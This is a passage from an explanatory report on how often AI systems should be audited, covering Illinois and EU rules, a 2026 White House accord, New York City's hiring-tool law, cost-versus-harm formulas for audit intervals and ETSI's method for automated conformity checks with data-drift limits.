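Developers preparing for the Illinois Act still have a reason to follow the federal bill. The office of Rep. Obernolte (2026), the bill's lead sponsor, describes it as a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Illinois's emergency management agency can designate a federal law as an alternative way to comply if its rules on incident reporting and independent audits are equivalent or stricter. A developer that chose this option could rely on one audit for both governments, but a breach of the federal rules would then also breach the Illinois Act.

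Two California bills from 2025 are more about who may audit than how often. SB 813, as introduced, would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with a state agency. As of July 2026, Illinois was the first state with a compulsory audit of frontier developers, so neither these bills nor Virginia's HB 797 had created one by then.

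### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls" and have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A committee of each company's board would evaluate the reports from internal and external auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced any means of enforcing it.

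The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to several, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
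- By the same date, each company will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These deadlines are awkward for the auditor, who needs criteria to audit against, because the companies have given themselves a month longer to write their minimum standards than to hire an auditor. The board committee is due to meet on or before the day the standards are due, when an auditor hired in late December will have had about a month to work. Unless a company moves faster than it has promised, its first board review will probably have to rely on reports from its own staff.

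The auditor's job also needs clarifying. In September, the auditor was to assess whether controls worked. Under the December statement, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) quotes from a Reuters report, the companies would form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An outside firm that monitored the models day to day would be helping to run the controls, so it would be poorly placed to judge them independently.

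Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can therefore keep the December promise by signing a contract. Anyone judging the pledge in 2027 will need to know whether the auditor has issued a report, what it covered and when the next one is due. The accord suggests that its steps might eventually become law, so the first contracts could influence what lawmakers later consider normal.

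### European audits of online platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has the most developed yearly audit requirement. Under Article 37, each very large platform or search engine must undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The law isn't specific to AI, but these platforms use AI to recommend content, choose advertisements and remove posts, and they have to assess the risks those systems create.

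The auditor's opinion must be positive, positive with comments, or negative. With either of the last two, the auditor also recommends improvements. The company then has a month to adopt a report in which it explains how it will carry out the recommendations or, for any it rejects, why and what it will do instead. Illinois also asks auditors for recommendations where they find deviations, but it doesn't require the developer to respond to them.

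Companies have up to three months to publish an audit report after receiving it, a delay that matters for systems that change quickly. The Act began to apply to the first group of platforms in late August 2023, and they published their first audit reports in late November 2024. The public therefore waited 15 months for the results of the first yearly audits, and some of the conduct they covered was more than a year old by then.

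### ISO/IEC 42001 certification

An organisation can also commit itself to regular audits by seeking certification under ISO/IEC 42001, which came out in December 2023. No general law requires it, although a customer can make it a condition of a contract. Certification runs in a three-year cycle under the rules that ISO sets for certifying bodies:

1. An initial audit in two stages checks first the documents and then how the organisation applies them.
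2. A surveillance audit follows within 12 months of the decision to certify, and another in the next calendar year.
3. A full recertification audit takes place before the certificate expires at the end of the third year.

A surveillance audit is narrower than the first audit. The auditor checks what has changed, whether the organisation has fixed earlier problems, how it handles complaints, and whether it has carried out its own internal audits and management reviews. The auditor can review the rest of the system on another visit within the cycle.

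The standard covers how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects mistakes. If the software firm had a certificate, the supermarket would know that the firm had a working procedure for dealing with bias, but not how often the ranking tool picks women, because the auditor doesn't need to measure that. The organisation also chooses which activities the certificate covers, so the supermarket should check that it covers the ranking tool.

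### The EU AI Act

The AI Act provides for outside audits, but most makers of high-risk systems will face only duties that they carry out themselves. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education and credit, and safety parts of products such as lifts and medical devices.

Article 72 requires whoever puts a high-risk system on the market to monitor it for as long as it is in use. The company must write a monitoring plan, collect data on the system's performance, including data from deployers, and use it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The Act sets no interval for these checks, and the monitoring must be proportionate to the risks. In the hiring example, the software firm would have this duty. The supermarket, as deployer, would have to monitor the tool in operation, tell the firm about problems and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

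This is monitoring rather than an audit, and no outsider has to look at the results unless a regulator asks. Hiring tools don't need outside approval before sale either, because the Act lets their makers assess them internally. A European employer could therefore use a compliant ranking tool that no independent auditor had examined.

Under the EU AI Act, outside bodies examine some high-risk systems, mainly those built into products that already need independent approval, and certain biometric systems. Their certificates last up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four years for other high-risk uses. A body can renew a certificate after a fresh assessment, but a substantial modification requires a new assessment sooner. If the body has approved a company's quality management system, it must also audit the company periodically to check that the company still follows that system.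 The Act doesn't define "periodic", so the certifying body decides how often to audit.

The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for hiring tools and similar high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

General-purpose models fall under separate rules. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives their developers a voluntary way to comply. Developers of the most powerful models who sign its safety chapter agree to assess their own safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate. They also agree to send the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, an updated risk report on their most capable models at least every six months. A developer can skip an update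 if the model and its uses haven't changed, or if a more capable model is less than a month from release.

Six months is shorter than any outside audit interval in the table, but the developer decides whether anything relevant has changed. The code calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases, but they test the model and don't have to reach a verdict on the company.

### Duties to review, report or publish

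A law can require both a yearly audit and duties on shorter timelines that involve no auditor. Illinois's law has several such duties, and they will often produce newer information than the audit does.

| Rule | What the company must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Monitor a high-risk system under a written plan | Throughout its use |
| EU code of practice | Assess its own safety framework | At least every 12 months |
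| EU code of practice | Update the risk report on its most capable models | At least every 6 months, with exceptions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Review its safety framework | At least yearly |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a report on a new or substantially modified frontier model | By the day of release |
| Illinois SB 315 | Send the state a summary of risks from its internal use of models | Every 3 months, or on another agreed schedule |
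| Illinois SB 315 | Report a critical safety incident to the state | Within 72 hours |

Levi and colleagues note that New York also allows 72 hours for reporting an incident and California allows 15 days. An auditor can use these documents as evidence and as reasons to start an event review, but the developer writes all of them. An organisation that relies on them between audits is trusting the developer to notice its own problems, and in Illinois the yearly auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported its incidents.

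### Compliance in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 offers the best evidence of what happens after a legislature requires yearly audits. An employer or employment agency may not use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses such a tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

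The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the share of a group that the tool selects, divided by the share it selects from the most-selected group. If the supermarket's tool puts forward 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city law sets no minimum, and an employer may keep using a tool with a low ratio. The audit also does not have to cover age, so it could miss a sudden fall in interviews for applicants over fifty.

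Few employers appear to have published the required documents. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for them at 391 employers, as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The 95% of employers that published nothing did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules apply only when a tool replaces human judgement or outweighs the other factors in a decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that publishes nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that its recruiters have the final say, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, so Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". The same discretion could make the published results look better than those of a typical tool. Nearly all the published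 audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, as one would expect if employers with worse results had found reasons not to publish.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law hadn't established an effective auditing regime. It didn't make clear which tools needed an audit or who counted as an independent auditor, and auditors struggled to get the data they needed from employers and software vendors.

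In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on the city's enforcement. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department.

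The Comptroller's result is stronger evidence of weak enforcement than the student survey, because two sets of officials looked at the same companies and reached very different counts. It doesn't show how common violations are, since the cases were only potential violations and 32 companies is a small sample. Neither study measured whether audits made hiring fairer.

The fines gave employers little reason to comply. A first violation costs up to $500 and each later one up to $1,500, although every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Rejected applicants also have no easy way to discover that an employer used an unaudited tool, so complaints were likely to be rare.

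Illinois has avoided part of this problem because it bases its audit requirement on computing power and revenue, and so few companies are large enough to qualify that the attorney general can notice if a report is missing. From January 2027, developers will also have to file a yearly disclosure statement, and the state will publish the names of those that do. Missing audits should therefore be easier to spot than in New York City, but the state will still need someone who can judge the quality of the audits it receives.

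## Setting an audit schedule

Most laws that require outside audits set one yearly interval for every system they cover. A schedule meant to keep an audit's conclusions accurate has to start from the system itself. Whoever draws it up can work through four steps:

1. List the claims that the audit should support.
2. Write down each claim's validity conditions, the facts that must stay true for the audit's conclusion to hold.
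3. Estimate how often those facts change.
4. Assign each claim a deep audit, an event review, an automated check or a combination of them.

### From claims to checks

A claim has to be specific enough that somebody could find it false. "The ranking tool is fair" is too vague to set an audit schedule for, because almost any change might affect it. The table lists narrower claims about the supermarket's tool, with invented rates of change.

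| Claim | Holds as long as | Likely pace of change | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men reach the shortlist at similar rates | The model, scoring weights and mix of applicants stay the same | Weekly for applicants, a few times a year for the model | Automated check, plus an event review for each new model |
| The tool ignores dates of birth | The filter on incoming CVs stays the same | With each software release | Event review |
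| Recruiters read past the first ten names | Staff, targets and screen layout stay the same | Over several months | Deep audit, with spot checks |
| The firm investigates complaints properly | The same team follows the same procedure | Over a year or more | Deep audit |

The estimates can come from the firm's release history, retirement notices and staff turnover. Without such records, the first year's schedule is a guess, and the auditor should correct it after counting a year's changes.

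For frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues also list incident response and security among the slow-changing subjects that suit a deep audit. They add training runs to the events that call for a review.

They add that the schedule should reflect the size of the risk and the uncertainty around it, not just the speed of change. The rules on who can copy a model's weights may change only once in two years, but a single mistake in them could let someone steal the model, so they need more frequent checks than their pace of change suggests.

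### Four activities with different intervals

*R-BED* divides the work slightly differently, into four activities:

- **Calendar review** takes place when a piece of evidence or an authorisation is about to expire, and establishes whether it is still current.
- **Continuous monitoring** detects when a measurement crosses a limit set in advance.
- **Scheduled challenge** means causing a failure on purpose to find out whether the safeguards and alarms work.
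- **Event-triggered reassessment** follows a change, an incident, a near miss or an expansion of what the system may do.

Scheduled challenges are a useful addition because they test whether an alarm works. Six months without an alert could mean that nothing went wrong or that the alarm is broken, and more monitoring can't show which. The supermarket's auditor could feed the alarm a week of false figures in which women's selection rate has halved, and time how long anyone takes to respond.

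Each system has a priority tier from one to four, which determines how often each activity happens. The tier depends on how bad the harm could be, how many people it could reach, how well tested the safeguards are, how recent the evidence is, and whether anyone would notice in time. In the top tier, software checks the signals daily, a person reviews them weekly, someone retests the safeguards monthly, and permission to operate expires after 90 days. In the lowest tier, the signal check is monthly, the human review and the retest are yearly, and permission lasts 365 days. A system that could do severe or irreversible harm never falls below the second tier.

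The ranking tool would start in the top tier if its owner rated wrongful rejection as serious, because applicants miss out on jobs before the statistics can reveal a pattern. *R-BED* offers its intervals only as illustrative defaults that don't come from data, and its author, Vishal Srivastava, states that nobody has validated any part of the framework in practice. The categories are worth borrowing, but each organisation will have to justify its own intervals.

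### Certificates that lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate list the conditions under which it is valid, as well as the usual date. These conditions could include the model version, the safety settings and the route by which users reach the model. If one of them changed materially, the certificate would be automatically flagged or downgraded until the auditor had reviewed the change. They call this live certification, and mention a fixed expiry date as a simpler alternative. Similarly, an aviation organisation must apply to amend its approval if its activities change so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

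AI developers update their products much more often than aviation companies change their organisation, so a rule that suspended the whole certificate after every change would leave a frequently updated product suspended for much of the year. Customers would learn to ignore the suspensions, and developers would have a strong incentive to describe their changes as minor.

*R-BED* tries to solve this with a register that links each piece of evidence to the components it depends on. The consequence of a change depends on its size and on how critical the link is. If the link is critical, a patch leads to a review by a person, a minor change leads to a retest, and a major change invalidates the evidence. If the link is peripheral, even a major change leads to a review at most. Evidence awaiting a retest can support the existing permission until a stated deadline, but it can't justify giving the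 system new powers.

Srivastava describes a hypothetical customer service agent that can issue refunds and is supported by four pieces of evidence. A major model update invalidates one piece, requires a retest of another and a review of a third, and does not affect the fourth. A patch to the agent's system prompt affects none of them.

That last result calls for caution, because the length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. The altered system prompts behind the Grok incidents of 2025 show how much a change to an instruction can do. The register also works only if somebody has declared the right links. *R-BED* does guard against cases where nobody has declared any, by requiring that evidence without links be retested after any change bigger than a patch.

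### Substantial modification in the EU

Lapsing certificates and event reviews both need a definition of material change that people can apply when a change happens. The EU AI Act's legal version is a "substantial modification", after which a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the maker didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

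CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank, applies the definition to a retailer that has bought a tool for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. Suppose the retailer starts using it to pick staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. That is probably a substantial modification. The paper also describes four more ordinary changes, and finds all of them ambiguous:

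- The retailer uses the tool for every job it advertises.
- It retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool.

These are the changes that a real hiring tool is most likely to go through, so the definition is least helpful in the cases where people will most need it. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet published its guidance on the subject. Whether a change counts as substantial matters to the retailer as well as the vendor, because a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on its maker's legal duties.

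Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance. On a literal reading, some routine upgrades would require a new assessment. CERRE argues for a narrower reading, so that companies aren't afraid to improve their products. The worry is reasonable, but large technology companies would gain from a narrow reading, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series.

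### Changes agreed in advance

Both the EU and the United States let a maker plan some changes at the start and carry them out later without a new assessment. Under the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after release are explicitly not substantial modifications if the maker determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the maker didn't foresee or plan, so it has a similar effect for other systems.

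The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses a "predetermined change control plan". The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the plan three parts: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of the changes' impact.

The FDA's 2024 edition of the same guidance explains what belongs in each part. It recommends a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on new data of the same type or accepting images from another make of scanner. The manufacturer sets the pass marks beforehand and states how often it expects to update the device. The device must keep its intended use. If an update misses its pass mark, or the manufacturer departs from the agreed method, the manufacturer will probably need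 a new submission before releasing the change, and selling the device without one would generally break the law.

The main difference from the EU is that the FDA has to authorise the plan along with the device. The maker of a European hiring tool carries out its own conformity assessment, so it can write its list of planned changes without outside approval. CERRE points out that makers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define that first assessment. A broad one could cover years of updates, although changes still have to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

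The American approach also has a gap, because once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer tests each update itself and the FDA doesn't intend to re-examine those updates when it reviews the manufacturer's next submission. An auditor who borrows the idea should check a sample of the updates during the deep audit. For the ranking tool, the agreed plan might allow retraining every three months on the same kind of applications, provided that no group's impact ratio falls below 0.9 on a test set that the auditor holds. If the new model fails that test, the old one stays in service.

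### Why general-purpose models have no agreed threshold

A definition based on departures from an assessed purpose doesn't work well for general-purpose models. CERRE observes that general-purpose systems usually haven't been assessed for a defined purpose, so there is no first assessment to compare with. An autonomous system may even take on a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it, such as screening applicants.

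Auditors also have no common unit for measuring how much an AI system has changed. Accountants can express an error as a share of profit. Brundage and colleagues contrast such financial thresholds with frontier AI, where people haven't agreed how large a change in capability should trigger a new certification. A five-point rise on a coding test could be trivial, or it could mean the model can now break into company networks. Changes can also be subtle, or build up over many updates that each look unimportant.

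Researchers at the JRC, the European Commission's science service, describe two ways to determine whether a modified model has become a new one. One compares the models' capabilities or their answers to individual questions. The other uses facts about the modification process as a proxy. Comparing answers is more direct, but the result depends on the choice of questions. A proxy is easier to standardise, but the fine-tuning experiments that Kaplan reviewed suggest that it can miss a small intervention with wide effects.

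Until people agree on a threshold, the auditor and the developer have to write their own into the contract. A workable definition would combine three triggers:

- **Named changes**, such as a new underlying model, a new tool or data source, a weaker safety filter, or a change in who oversees the system.
- **Measured changes**, meaning any shift in an important result beyond an agreed limit, whatever caused it.
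- **Accumulated changes**, meaning many small updates that together go beyond that limit.

CERRE and *R-BED* both raise the problem of small changes adding up, but neither gives a number. Comparing each new version with the one the auditor examined is part of the answer. If ten updates each lowered women's selection rate by one percentage point, each would look harmless compared with the previous version, but the total drop of ten points would be obvious compared with the audited version.

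The list of named changes should include changes to systems that feed into the audited one. In a hospital example from CERRE, a vendor updates a tool that scores patients' risk before surgery, as its plan allows. A separate ward alarm uses those scores to set its thresholds, so the alarm may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

### How long an audit stays current

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the interval matters. Suppose that material changes arrive at random, at an average rate of r a year, and that an auditor examines the system every T years. The chance that nothing has changed by time t after an audit is e^(−rt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of time during which the last audit still describes the system:

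(1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

If a system changes materially four times a year, for example, a yearly audit describes the current system about 25% of the time, and a quarterly one about 63%.

Suppose the auditor reviews every change and finishes two weeks after it happens. The evidence is current whenever there has been no change in the past two weeks, which is e^(−4 × 2/52), or about 86% of the time. This takes four reviews in an average year, as many as the quarterly schedule. Matching 86% with fixed dates would take more than twelve audits a year.

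The advantage depends on auditors hearing about the changes. If one change in four goes unannounced and only a yearly deep audit would find it, the 86% drops to 56%. Adding quarterly audits as a backstop would raise it to 79%. These figures are a reason to combine event reviews with scheduled audits and automated checks.

Slow reporting can also leave an audit out of date. If a system changes four times a year, a report published two months after the tests has about an even chance of describing an older version.

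These percentages measure whether the evidence is current. The verdict may be right much more often, because many material changes turn out on review not to have affected it.

### Balancing cost against harm

The same approach can suggest an interval between reviews. Let C be the cost of one review, p the chance that a material change is harmful, and h the harm per year from an undetected harmful change.

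Reviews every T years cost C/T a year. Harmful changes arrive at a rate of rp a year, and each lasts on average half an interval before the next review finds it, so the expected harm is rphT/2 a year. The total is:

C/T + rphT/2

Lengthening the interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which means −C/T² + rph/2 = 0, and therefore:

T = √(2C / (rph))

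Suppose a review costs $180,000, the system changes four times a year, each change has a one-in-ten chance of being harmful, and a problem causes $10 million of harm a year while it lasts. T is then √(360,000 / 4,000,000) = 0.3 years, or a little under four months.

| Schedule | Evidence current | Reviews, $m a year | Expected harm, $m a year | Total, $m a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 25% | 0.18 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
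| Every six months | 43% | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| Every 0.3 years | 58% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Quarterly | 63% | 0.72 | 0.50 | 1.22 |
| Monthly | 85% | 2.16 | 0.17 | 2.33 |
| Two weeks after each change | 86% | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.87 |

The total barely changes near the best interval, so rounding 0.3 years to three months adds almost nothing to it. An interval that is much too short or much too long raises the total substantially. The last row assumes that the auditor learns of every change immediately and that an event review costs as much as a full one, although it is usually narrower and should cost less.

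The formula has several weaknesses, and the hardest to fix is that nobody knows p, the probability that a change is harmful. Tracking studies give some idea of how often models change, but not of how often a change does harm. It may be more honest to start from a proposed schedule and calculate the value of p that would justify it. With the other figures unchanged, a yearly audit is the best choice only if about one change in 110 is harmful, and anyone who proposes a yearly audit can be asked whether they think that rate is realistic.

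Changes also tend to cluster, for example around a major release. If all four came in one month each year, the timing of an audit would matter more than the interval between audits, because an audit just after that month would stay current for most of the year, while one just before it would soon be out of date.

The formula also assumes that every review finds every problem. If each review has a 50% chance of detecting a harmful change, the change lasts three times as long on average, and the best interval between reviews falls to about nine weeks.

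Irreversible harm is the most serious exception. The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily and stops when somebody finds the cause, but nobody can take back stolen model weights or undo a death. *R-BED* holds that a small expected loss never makes an irreversible or prohibited harm acceptable. For such harms, the review has to come before the change goes live, whatever the formula gives.

Finally, h should include harm to everyone. The firm pays for the reviews, but rejected applicants bear most of the damage from a biased tool. If a tenth of the harm fell on the firm and it counted only that share, the formula would give an interval of about eleven months between audits.

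### A sample year

This example calendar for the ranking tool assumes one planned model replacement and a certificate that the auditor has to renew each quarter.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| All year | Automated checks compare the model version, settings and selection rates with those in the January audit |
| January | Deep audit of the tool, the firm's records and the way recruiters use the scores; agreement on planned changes and limits |
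| March, unannounced | Challenge: false figures go into the alarm, and the auditor times the response |
| April | Event review of the new model before any applicant encounters it; certificate renewal |
| May | Release; the auditor confirms that the firm installed the version that passed |
| July | Renewal, including the total of all small changes since January |
| August | Time reserved for an unplanned event review |
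| October | Renewal, with a check on whether the applicants for Christmas jobs resemble those in the January audit |
| November, unannounced | Test with new sample applications that the firm hasn't seen |
| December | Review of the schedule itself: missed changes, false alarms and late reviews |

The quarterly renewals are short because the auditor only confirms that the validity conditions still hold and repeats the tests that a change has affected. This schedule is lighter than *R-BED*'s defaults for the top tier, which include retesting the safeguards every month.

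A frontier developer could use the same outline with a second deep audit in July and many more event reviews. These might take place before a large training run, before staff start using a new model internally, before public release and after any serious incident. The schedule would also need more reserved time, which is useful only if qualified people are available to use it.

### Signs of a bad schedule

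Predictable dates let a developer prepare for the test. Before a January audit, staff can tidy the records, postpone a risky update until February and tune the model to last year's questions. An auditor can look for this by comparing the weeks around an audit with the rest of the year. Interviews and site visits need notice, but tests of a running system usually don't, so the auditor should run at least some of those tests on randomly chosen dates. *R-BED* also sets aside part of the monitoring budget for random audits, regardless of tier.

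Having too many triggers is as bad as having too few. If every edit to a prompt opens an event review, the reviewers fall behind and start approving changes without looking at them. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against over-reacting in this way. When unopened alerts pile up and a long run of reviews has changed nothing, the auditor should openly raise the thresholds for triggering a review and record why. *R-BED* sensibly requires giving the governance committee a list of the checks that there are too few resources to carry out, so that nobody quietly moves them to a lower tier.

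The most damaging fault in an audit schedule is starting a review after release. By then people rely on the new version, and withdrawing it is worse for the developer than a delay would have been. The announced release date can be misleading, because developers often test an update on randomly chosen users of the live product, or give selected customers a private preview, weeks before they announce it. The schedule should therefore count a change as released when it first affects a real person, for example when a new model ranks its first applicant.

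## Automated checks between audits

An automated check compares a measurement from a running system with a limit that people set beforehand. Writing the check is the hard part, because someone has to turn words in laws and standards, such as "fair" and "robust", into numbers that software can test.

ETSI's technical specification TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), describes a method for turning written requirements into measurable values. It is voluntary and, as Paul and Nandy point out in *Governance-as-Code* (2026), it isn't a harmonised standard, so following it doesn't give a company a legal presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act.

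### Turning a requirement into a check

ETSI illustrates the method with an imaginary company whose AI assistant summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies for staff. The main risk is that names, email addresses or phone numbers end up in summaries or logs, where they could leak. The company gets from that risk to a running check in eight steps:

1. **Scoping.** Staff list the rules that apply to the system. Where rules conflict, binding law comes before harmonised standards, and those come before industry practice and company policy. The company combines EU data protection law and the AI Act into one requirement: no readable personal data in answers or logs.
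2. **Quality dimensions.** Staff sort the requirement under broad headings, in this case privacy and accountability.
3. **Risks.** Under each heading they write down what could go wrong and which countermeasure deals with it. If the company decides to accept a risk, that risk drops out of the assessment.
4. **Metric and limit.** The company chooses the share of outputs and log entries in which software detects personal data. The limit is 0.5%.
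5. **Measurement.** One tool recognises names and another searches for patterns such as email addresses. They scan the logs and a sample of outputs every week and whenever a new version goes live.
6. **Evidence storage.** The system stores the results, the comparison with the limit and the report, and keeps the measurement evidence for 180 days.
7. **Report.** For July 2025 the measured share is 0.3%. The software generates a report that links this figure to the limit, the requirement and the evidence file.
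8. **Conformity status.** Because 0.3% is below the limit, the recorded status is "conformant". Above 0.5%, the company would have to revoke or adjust it.

People carry out the first five steps, which produce a machine-readable file that configures the software and a human-readable version that customers, regulators or other interested parties can approve. Those parties approve it again only if the system, its data or the requirements change significantly. The remaining steps repeat automatically.

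### What a pass at 0.3% leaves open

The company's requirement was no personal data, but its limit allows one leak in every 200 entries. ETSI explains that a limit of zero is often impractical because detection tools raise false alarms. That is a fair reason for some tolerance, but the tools can also miss leaks. If the tools caught only 60% of leaks and raised no false alarms, a measured rate of 0.3% would mean a true rate of 0.5%, which is the limit. The company needs to test its tools on tickets whose contents it knows, and anyone relying on the 0.3% should also ask how many records it is based on.

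A monthly figure can also hide a bad week. Four equally busy weeks with leak rates of 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1% and 0.9% average 0.3%. Since the scan runs weekly, the report could list each week's result.

The storage period is also too short for a yearly deep audit. An auditor who arrived in January would find no measurement evidence from before about July, and could not check whether the passes recorded in spring were correct. The company should keep evidence at least until the auditor has finished the next deep audit, which on a yearly schedule means well over 365 days. If privacy law prevents it from keeping the original tickets that long, it could keep redacted extracts or have the auditor examine a sample before the tickets are deleted.

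### Comparison with a traditional audit

ETSI compares its method with an audit under ISO's general auditing guideline. The stages are similar, but the work happens at different times.

| Stage | Traditional audit | ETSI's method |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The auditor identifies them for each audit | The organisation compiles them before automated assessment begins |
| Planning | The auditor sets the scope, assesses risks and assigns the team | The organisation also defines metrics and limits and sets up the software |
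| Evidence | The auditor interviews, observes and reads documents during a fixed period | Software collects logs, settings and test results throughout operation |
| Findings | The auditor judges the evidence against the criteria | Software compares each result with its limit |
| Report | The auditor issues a formal report at the end | Software updates the reports and the conformity status |
| Follow-up | The auditor verifies the corrections | The next measurement tests whether the result is back within the limit |

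Automated assessments differ from traditional audits mainly in when people exercise judgement. A traditional auditor who finds something odd can ask about it and change the plan. In an automated assessment, people decide what counts as a problem when they set the limits, perhaps months before a check runs.

Software makes follow-up faster but can make it shallower. If the leak rate falls back to 0.2%, the next scan will record a pass whether engineers fixed the cause or customers sent fewer phone numbers that week.

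### Self-assessment, third-party assessment and certification

The automated report can lead to a verdict by three routes:

- **Self-assessment:** the system's provider reviews its own report and records the status.
- **Third-party assessment:** an independent body gets access to the report and evidence and reaches its own conclusion.
- **Certification:** an accredited body audits the report from either of the other routes and decides whether to issue, keep or revoke a certificate.

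In all three, the company under assessment defines the scope, leads the choice of metrics and runs the measuring equipment. An outside auditor verifies or formally accepts those choices only "where applicable". A buyer who sees "third-party assessment" should therefore ask whether the auditor tested the metrics or only read the results.

ETSI also describes a "living certificate", in which the certifying body's computers read the evidence as it arrives and can renew or revoke the certificate automatically. The provider is liable for supplying sound evidence, and the certifying body for applying its decision rules correctly. This goes further than the live certification proposed by Brundage and colleagues, in which an automatic flag leads to a review by an auditor. Automatic revocation could protect users quickly, but a broken sensor could also cause a sound product to lose its certificate.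 A safer arrangement would let software suspend a certificate and leave the final decision to a person.

### Data drift in a demand forecaster

In ETSI's other example, which ends in a failure, an imaginary firm forecasts the coming week's sales of thousands of products for an online shop. Its model learned from past sales, so a new trend or a competitor's campaign could make the forecasts worse. Every day and at each deployment, the firm checks for data drift, which means that recent data no longer resemble the training data.

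The firm uses the Population Stability Index (PSI), which *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) describes as the dominant drift measure in industry. To calculate it, the firm divides the data into groups and compares each group's share:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is group i's share of the training data, pᵢ is its share of the recent data, and Σ means the sum over all groups. The index is zero if no group's share has changed. A group adds to the index whether its share grows or shrinks, because the two factors always have the same sign.

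ETSI gives only the result, 0.27. These invented figures for the prices of products sold would produce it:

| Price | Training share (q) | Recent share (p) | p − q | ln(p / q) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under €10 | 25% | 10% | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| €10 to €20 | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| €20 to €50 | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Over €50 | 25% | 45% | 0.20 | 0.588 | 0.118 |
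| **Total** | | | | | **0.27** |

The index has been above the firm's limit of 0.20 for three days in a row. On 7 August 2025 the software changes the status to "non-conformant (temporary)". The report includes a plan to retrain the model on recent data and update how it scales its inputs by 15 August.

The plan has a weakness because the PSI measures changes in inputs, not forecast errors. After retraining, the firm will compare new data with a new training set, so the index will probably fall even if the forecasts are no better. Customers could also start buying different quantities at the same prices, which would make the forecasts much less accurate without changing the index. The firm learns the true sales within a week, so it should also check its errors directly.

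A drift index is more useful for the ranking tool, whose errors take months to show. If fewer applicants over fifty get interviews but the index for applicants' ages is close to zero, the age mix hasn't changed much, so the auditor can look first at the model and the recruiters.

### Choosing a drift limit

The usual limits are conventions. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) attributes the best-known rule to Lewis: a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measuring the quality of medical data, treats anything above 0.2 as significant.

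Neither rule accounts for sample size. If two samples of n and m records come from an unchanged population, nm/(n + m) times the PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution, a standard curve for measuring chance differences. Its shape depends on the number of groups. With ten groups and 100 records in each sample, the PSI would exceed 0.20 about 35% of the time even though nothing had changed. With 10,000 records in each, a PSI of only 0.004 would be statistically significant, though probably too small to matter.

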